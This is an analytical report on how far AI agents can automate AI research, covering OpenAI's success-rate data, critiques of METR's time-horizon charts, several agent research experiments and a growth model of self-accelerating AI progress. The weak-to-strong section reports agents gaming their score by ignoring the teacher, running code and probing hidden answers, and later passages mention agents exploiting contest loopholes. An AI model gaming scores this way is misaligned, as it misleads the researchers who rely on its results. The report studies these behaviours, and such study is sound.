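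OpenAI's report for November gave estimates of how often agents finished tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The report's title, *The jagged frontier*, refers to how much success varied with the kind of work. Success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for software that serves models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which developers train and test models. In broader categories, agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims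 AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

When success rates differ this much between types of task, the average can rise even if the agents stay the same. If researchers hand over equal numbers of monitoring tasks, with a 79% success rate, and serving-software tasks, with a 25% success rate, the average is 52%. If they learn from experience and make monitoring 70% of what they hand over, the average rises to 63%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that some of the improvement may reflect such changes. Changes in what researchers delegate could also make improvement look smaller than it is. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them vaguer and more difficult work, and OpenAI had noted in September that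 researchers were delegating higher-level tasks.

In an internal survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. These are hypothetical choices by people at a company that sells the product, but they suggest that an agent can be very useful even if it fails half the time, as long as someone can spot the failures.

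### Naam's case that the charts are wrong

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to argue against any forecasting from METR's chart. Naam estimated that agents could complete tasks of up to about nine minutes with 80% success at Google, which had published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward for failures that may not have been the agent's fault, such as ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and errors in the tools.

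Naam compared these figures with horizons projected from benchmark scores. Among models METR has tested, each five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has come with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Projecting newer models' horizons from their scores gives a figure 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. By Naam's account, the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. The comparison largely omits Anthropic because the company had not released equally detailed data.

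A large gap does not by itself refute the forecasts, because, as Naam accepts, even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take two years at METR's latest pace. The more serious claim is that the gap is widening. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. If that continued, benchmark horizons could reach months while agents in real laboratories remained unreliable on all but short tasks.

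### How much of the gap is real

Much depends on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's two ranges of task length are enough for a rough version of METR's curve, if tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7, the midpoints on a scale of doublings. The curve then gives these horizons for work at OpenAI:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
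| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

The October figure for 80% happens to match Naam's, though it lacks Naam's correction. Both 80% figures are shaky because they extend a curve from tasks lasting hours down to tasks lasting minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Even so, this pattern supports Naam on reliability and contradicts any suggestion that agents have stalled. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

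A likely reason is that some real tasks fail however short they are. If one task in ten were impossible, because the request made no sense or a tool was broken, the 50% horizon on GPT-5's curve from earlier would fall modestly, from 137 minutes to 104, but the 80% horizon would fall by more than half, from 25 minutes to 11. If one task in five were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% at any task length, however capable it was. Naam's correction is meant to remove such failures, and Naam reports that the overall conclusions hold despite uncertainty about the correction's size. But a measure this sensitive to a few bad requests is a poor guide to capability growth. OpenAI's figures also lack a human success rate for comparison, and a new employee given the same requests would fail at some of them too.

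Context accounts for another large part of the gap. METR's contractors start each task with about as much context as a new hire, whereas OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR times. At that ratio, a repair that takes a contractor five hours might take the person who wrote the program half an hour. METR would count the repair as a five-hour task, while OpenAI would count it as a half-hour task if its estimates assume someone who knows the code. Dividing Naam's gaps by ten leaves factors of about three and four. But ten is the top of the range, and it is unclear whose working time OpenAI is estimating, so the true adjustment may be much smaller.

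This adjustment doesn't make the agents more useful. A company that wants to automate its research has to replace people who know the code, so the shorter figure is the relevant one for the self-improvement loop. Steven Byrnes's point about knowledge that builds up over months of a project applies here. If agents start every task as newcomers, METR's method compares them with people who are also newcomers.

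Naam's benchmark figure is also a projection, and METR's measurements give a smaller gap. The longest measured 80% horizon Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, rather than 33 times, though it comes from an older model by another company. Context alone still can't explain a gap that large. The rest probably reflects the messiness of real work and the kinds of task researchers hand over, but the published figures don't separate these two factors.

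The gap may be more informative when expressed as a delay. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes on real tasks, almost the same as GPT-5's horizon on METR's benchmark 14 months earlier. In March 2026, their horizon was 51 minutes, a little below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark result from a year before. By this rough comparison, real work at OpenAI trailed the benchmark by a little over a year both times. The multiple has widened because benchmark horizons have been doubling faster than horizons on real work, but the delay has grown only slightly. The delay would grow much more if the horizon on real work kept doubling every five months.

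Forecasters who treat METR's chart as a measure of real research are therefore likely to expect automation too early, perhaps by a year, and perhaps by much more for work that requires high reliability, such as managing an expensive training run unsupervised. Neither METR nor OpenAI has published a trend for success rates near 99%.

### Work that is hard to mark

Both sets of figures are most informative about work with a clear outcome. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November report also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers design such tests themselves, so they could tell a good one from a plausible one, and they considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse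 than people. The models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable problems evidently doesn't carry over to such work.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. This is another case of models scoring high on benchmarks before they can work dependably, though the result gives little indication of how far they fell short.

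OpenAI's researchers also described where the central ideas in their latest models came from. Pretraining researchers, who work on the long first stage in which a model learns from text, credited every core idea in GPT-6 Astra to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed about two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and safety monitoring still attributed all the main ideas to people. They generally thought they were better than the agents at choosing what to pursue, though one had no confidence that this would last.

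## Agents given research problems: three experiments on whether agency is enough

OpenAI's researchers give agents separate tasks and mostly decide what to pursue themselves. To automate research fully, an agent would have to take on a whole problem, which means thinking of approaches, testing them, interpreting the results and deciding when to abandon an approach. In 2026, three teams gave agents problems of this size, with days and thousands of dollars to work with. In the first experiment, agents far outscored two human researchers at getting a weak model to train a stronger one. In the second, agents failed to write an acceptable paper on either of two questions that research teams had just worked on. The third was a contest to speed up the training of a small model, and the best agent found improvements that would have cost roughly $3,000 in human labour.

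### A weak teacher and a strong student

AI safety researchers expect that people will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the researcher has to use those labels to train a stronger model that outperforms the weak one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were given this problem.

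Their score was the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the examples right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

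The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23.

Each agent had its own computer, and all nine shared a forum and a store of code. They could send predictions to a server and get a score back as often as they liked. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets, then left it to propose and test its own ideas. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

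Most of their methods were fairly simple. One that scored 0.68 first trained the strong model on the half of the examples whose labels the teacher was most confident about, then on the full set in smaller steps. Wen and colleagues called a few others "alien". One of these, which scored 0.75, checked how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped the examples internally, then trained the strong model only on the half that fitted best.

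The comparison with the human researchers is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. At $150 an hour, the wage METR (2026) uses for a junior AI researcher, the human week comes to $16,800 before computing costs. The agents did much better for similar money, though this doesn't show that one agent is a better researcher than one person.

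The agents also tried to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics version of the task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In a programming version, where the model had to say whether a piece of code worked, agents ran the code. They also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks.

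Even when nobody cheats, unlimited scoring lets an agent try hundreds of variations and keep the best, which partly selects for methods that happen to suit that particular test. Results on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse.

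Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected their implementation was at fault, since they had tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's opinions. That is plausible, but a company trying to improve its main models needs methods that work at full scale, and the study did not demonstrate one.

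People contributed the problem, the scoring method and the starting directions. Wen and colleagues tested how much the directions mattered by running nine agents without them. These agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as training the model on its own predictions, and scored a little under 0.7. A sentence or so of human guidance per agent thus made a large difference. When the researchers gave more guidance by prescribing a fixed sequence of steps, the agents could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it, and they did worse.

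### Two questions from unpublished papers

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a single number measures success, which is unusual in research. Developers have also tested systems on open-ended work by submitting AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only those accepted, and the reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

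In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the submission's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to review the agent's paper.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by altering the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The detector had to warn when changes in the incoming data had made the model less accurate, without knowing the right answers for that data.

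For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate computing budget, and full web access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send its drafts to AI reviewers. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Before the runs, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would earn at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%.

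Both papers were rejected. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called the choice of experiments "bizarre", and both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but people had to repair only one fault in the software around the model. They also extended the deadline by a day (included in the six days) and asked for a more readable rewrite. The agents' early hypotheses were good too, and both reviewers said these resembled their own first ideas.

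The research went wrong soon after that. The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests with artificially altered data. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed course afterwards. With more than 100 hours left, the detector agent settled on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked to design could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, objected that a few failed attempts do not prove that such a detector is impossible.

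Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the work relied on hand-picked data. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They seemed unable to tell a fatal criticism from a minor one. When one outside AI reviewer was more lenient than the rest, both agents cited its verdict as important evidence in their final reports.

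They also left most of their money unspent. The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the detector agent about 40%, although both could check their budgets at any time. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

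A weakness in the software around Opus 4.8 could have caused some of this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, leaving little for larger tests or writing. It did find a dataset that had changed naturally over time, a clear improvement, but its paper again contributed nothing new.

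Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were so low that one more point would not have turned either rejection into an acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they released the reviews so others could check their interpretation. The design may have pushed the agents towards weak negative results, because they had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing. The original teams had much more time and computing power, but that can't be the main reason for the failure, because the Opus agents used less than half of their budget.

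One reassuring result was that the agents did no significant cheating and abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This behavior was quite different from that in the weak-to-strong study, perhaps because these agents had no running score to exploit.

### The expenditure horizon

METR's experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a problem that has a precise score and that people had already worked hard on. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

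An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person would with the same money. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones, because agents tend to make quick gains and then level off, whereas human progress in the speedrun has been steady. Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice wouldn't double the gain, because the second run would mostly find the same improvements. METR calls this an apple-picking model, in which a second picker of the same height doesn't help once the lower branches are bare.

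To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 140 hours and brought a total improvement of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate from the code how many hours every record took, and scaled the result up to match what the contributors remembered. That gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

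This figure may well be too low. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and people remember such work imperfectly. One contributor also estimated spending about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and conversation. METR left these hours out of its estimate, although its total for all work on the 82 records is only 1,650 hours.

METR then gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each. They started from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. METR reran their solutions many times, because timings vary and a lucky run can look like progress. After these checks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

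The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the longest of these runs cost far less than the roughly $250,000 that METR estimates for all the human labour in the speedrun. The agents spent their money inefficiently, with experiments taking 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Better software could reduce that cost, but METR doubts that it would raise the maximum speed-up, because the agents were running out of improvements they could find.

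The volunteer who maintains the speedrun thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". For instance, an agent might adjust a setting slightly, which helps this model and probably no other. The best idea came from GPT-5.5, which used its own timing records to find that the chips were waiting for data, then rewrote the program that supplied it. Some of the rejected ideas exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model touched the target.

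Several features of the experiment could bias the result. The 78th record already included some work by AI, which would leave fewer of the improvements that agents are good at finding. If the developers had trained their models on the speedrun, the result would overstate how well the agents do on new problems. METR tested the agents working alone, so its figures don't measure how much the agents would help a contributor who chose which tasks to give them.

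Newer models may do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a similar contest to train an image classifier. Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 could improve on the record, so the evaluators let them start from an older solution. Fable 5 started from the record itself and did best both at the contest and at exploiting loopholes in the instructions.

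### A clear score and room to improve

Agents did little on the speedrun even though it has one of the clearest scores in AI research, so a clear score does not guarantee success. Another test of training speed suggests what else matters. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small model, and Claude has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

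The difference between 52 times and 1.5% comes mainly from how much waste the starting code contains. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on this and doesn't translate into the speed of real training. Comparing models on the same code is more informative, and on that measure Claude went from below a skilled person's result to thirteen times as good within a year. But nobody had spent two years removing waste from that code beforehand, as volunteers had for the speedrun.

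The weak-to-strong problem also had plenty of room for improvement, since the human researchers had recovered less than a quarter of the gap. So far, agents have done best where they get a clear score and people haven't already found most of the easy improvements. AI companies have a lot of work like this, such as internal software that nobody has had time to speed up. Their core methods for training their main models are probably more like the speedrun, because many capable people have been improving them for years.

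### Whether models can tell which experiment to run

Research judgement is hard to test because nobody knows what would have happened if a researcher had chosen differently. Anthropic tried to get around this by using records of sessions in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

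The models have an advantage at these moments because the researcher's choice was already known to be poor. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, its suggestions would be better than the researcher's half the time only if researchers made poor choices in about two-thirds of cases. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, although the judge was also a Claude model.

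*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with people directly, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in which experienced researchers strongly preferred one to the other. It estimated that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time, while Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so the model was only just distinguishable from chance. A commenter objected that the researchers had apparently spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and the model might judge better with more time.

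Running the experiments a model proposes tests its judgment better than checking whether it agrees with experts, who can be wrong. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave seven recent papers on language processing to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, and three AI models assessed the results.

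The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of the five in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But the models tended to write down their most obvious idea first, and always picking the first one they wrote worked about as well. The assessors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those went beyond the original paper in ways few researchers would have thought of. Only 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, so people might pick little better.

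Agents have a related weakness in choosing questions that matter. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked its own topics and turned five of them into finished papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty. The paper concludes that choosing important questions is where such agents need the most work.

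### Part of agency or a second gap

Agency overlaps with research judgement because it includes choosing what to do next. Several of the failures in the shadow evaluations were failures of agency. Keeping a paper to nine pages or noticing that most of the budget is left doesn't require research taste, and an agent whose reviewer has rejected its paper fifteen times has all the information it needs to try something else. These failures fit an old pattern in which AI systems have more knowledge than they can act on, and training on longer projects may well correct it.

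Remembering every instruction wouldn't fix the agents' other failures, such as not knowing what data would convince an expert or which of twenty criticisms was fatal. The collaborators on the shadow evaluations disagreed about the underlying cause. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had stuck to an early belief.

Kanke's experiment separates judgement from agency better, because the models only had to propose and rank experiments, while another agent did the long work of carrying them out. Their rankings were still not clearly useful. Together with the human comparison in *TASTE*, this suggests that judgement is at least partly a second gap, which longer time horizons won't necessarily close. The gap may not be very wide, though. Models do somewhat better than chance on most of these tests, and a few of OpenAI's researchers already credit Codex with helping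 to develop the central ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has argued that a lack of judgement may matter less than it seems, partly because quantity can make up for quality. If agents can run experiments very cheaply, they may eventually find what a researcher with excellent taste would have found sooner. Wen and colleagues similarly question whether research needs taste or just diversity, since methods that look elegant often lose to plain ones. Their results give some support to diversity. The vague starting directions didn't identify the best ideas, and seem to have helped mainly by keeping the agents from all trying the same thing.

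But trying everything works only when each attempt takes little time and money and the score is reliable. A training run in the weak-to-strong study took less than two hours. METR notes that for some improvements to the largest models, a company may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether they work. It can test many ideas on small models first, but then someone has to judge which results will hold up at full scale. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste, describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same number of chips.

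*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on the size of this multiplier when the score is clear. The paper tests a research agent with an added language model that chooses which of the agent's candidate solutions are worth running. The agent's average score on a set of machine learning problems rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with the added model, and to 0.729 when that model could run small pilot experiments first. These gains are modest, either because choosing well adds little on such problems or because the models aren't yet good enough at it to show how much it could add.

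Anthropic's main reply is that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Anthropic says that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already very good at this work. Vladimir Nesov similarly claims that settled methods could keep self-improvement going without original ideas. Anthropic adds that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people could spend their time setting directions, and each could steer far more research than before.

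That last point is a convincing argument for faster research, but it describes people working with AI, not a loop that runs without them. The claim about incremental work is weaker than it looks, because the NanoGPT speedrun consists almost entirely of small improvements, and agents working alone soon stopped finding them, at least with the models of early 2026. Incremental research also requires constant choices. Anthropic itself describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step, and when its researchers had chosen well, its models seldom suggested anything better.

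The company also suggests that taste may be another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes. Developers would need a way to score it during training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI reviewers might provide one, since they found many of the same flaws as the experts. However, both papers in their main experiment were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Giving the same reviewers the human teams' papers would help show whether they can also recognise good research.

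## The software-only loop: when automated research would accelerate itself

Agents still can't do AI research without people. If they could, a company could have as many AI researchers as its chips could run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether progress would then keep getting faster even if the company never added another chip.

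### How many AI researchers one company could run

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this workforce from how much text OpenAI's chips can produce. The chips that run finished models can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a token is on average a little shorter than a word. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, the chips could support 20 million researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies currently employ.

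The workforce could be much smaller at first. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Forethought considers that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. OpenAI would also have to stop using the chips to serve customers. The calculation measures how much models write, which can differ a lot from how much they achieve. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested went through fifteen rounds of revision without producing an acceptable paper.

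Even a small initial workforce of AI researchers could grow quickly. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software were the only cause, the same chips could run 100 times as many AI researchers after somewhere between eight months and two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so growth would be slower than that. By comparison, the number of human researchers in the US took seventy years to grow 100-fold.

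Chan and colleagues describe a two-part mechanism in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and this workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Eth and Davidson are co-authors, so the paper isn't independent support for their argument. The paper lists four sources of friction: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as training runs. Of these, the basic model of the loop includes only diminishing returns.

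### From papers to a growth equation

Forethought introduces the model with a single AI researcher who writes one "paper" a month, each representing a small step forward. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

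If the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work required for each doubling of efficiency grows by less than a factor of two, because each doubling also doubles the workforce.

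The general version comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves.
- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) describes how well the work divides among many researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate.
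- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same staff can improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.4, every doubling of efficiency reduces the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve by about a quarter.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L equals C × A, where C is the compute available for running AI researchers. Doubling efficiency then doubles the workforce. Putting C × A in place of L gives

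dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With the number of chips fixed, only the last term changes. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the larger workforce from each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 1.52, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 0.76. Together, these effects make progress 15% faster with each doubling.

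### Two different quantities called r

Returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. When research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of effort. In the example, r is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

Ord uses the same letter, r, for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in this example. The ratio and the exponent are both above 1 when λ is larger than β and below 1 when it is smaller, so either shows whether the loop accelerates. But confusing them gives the wrong speed. Using the ratio, 1.5, as Ord's exponent would imply that progress becomes ten times as fast after a 100-fold gain in efficiency, when it actually takes a 100,000-fold gain. Published estimates of r generally refer to the ratio.

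The loop's speed depends on λ as well as on the ratio r, because the exponent in the growth rate, λ − β, equals λ × (1 − 1/r). Two loops with the same r can therefore accelerate at very different rates if research is easier to divide among many workers in one than in the other.

### How long until progress is ten times as fast

The table shows how long a fully automated loop would take to reach ten times its initial pace. The first two rows have the same r and start with efficiency tripling every year, in line with the older estimates of past progress. The third row uses λ, β and the initial growth rate from Chan and colleagues.

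| λ | β | r | Initial growth in efficiency | Total efficiency gain when the pace is 10 times as fast | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3× a year | 100,000-fold | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 3× a year | 1,000-fold | 2.5 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | about 6× a year | 370-fold | 1.2 years |

The times come from adding up how long each small gain in efficiency takes. The result is

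time = 0.9 / ((λ − β) × g)

where g is the initial growth rate, written as a natural logarithm (1.1 for tripling every year). Doubling either the initial growth rate or the difference between λ and β halves the time. With 1 in place of 0.9, the formula gives the date of the mathematical singularity. The pace is therefore only ten times its initial level when nine-tenths of the time to the singularity has passed, and nearly all the dramatic growth comes at the end, where the model is least believable.

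Chan and colleagues themselves arrive at 17 months, which they round to 1.5 years, because their calculation raises the pace only at the end of each doubling. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Their time is shorter than those in the first two rows partly because they start from a newer and higher estimate of past progress, in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. If efficiency initially tripled every year instead, with the same λ and β, the time would be 2.1 years.

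The other reason is the difference between their λ and β, and here the figure is poorly supported. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, so each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. The value is an average of estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They call exponents above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio is more reliable. With r and the initial growth rate as in the third row, the pace takes 21 months to increase tenfold if λ is 1, and about three years if λ is 0.6.

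However, all three rows start from a pace that people have already achieved, so they leave out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers take over from thousands of people. Forethought guesses that this jump could shorten the first doubling of AI software to about a month. If r were 3, the next doublings would take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If r were 0.7, they would take 41 days, 55 days, 74 days and 100 days, and the five doublings together would still improve AI software about 30-fold in a little under a year.

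By Forethought's rough estimate, that is similar to today's rate of AI progress once growth in hardware is included. Forethought also tried a more extreme case in which the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year then brings about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, the second year one and a half years' worth, and the third year one. An r below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration but still allows a short burst of very fast progress if the initial jump is large enough.

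### Estimating r from published papers

To estimate r, researchers need the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, neither of which is easy to get. If efficiency doubled every eight months while effort doubled every twelve, r would be 1.5.

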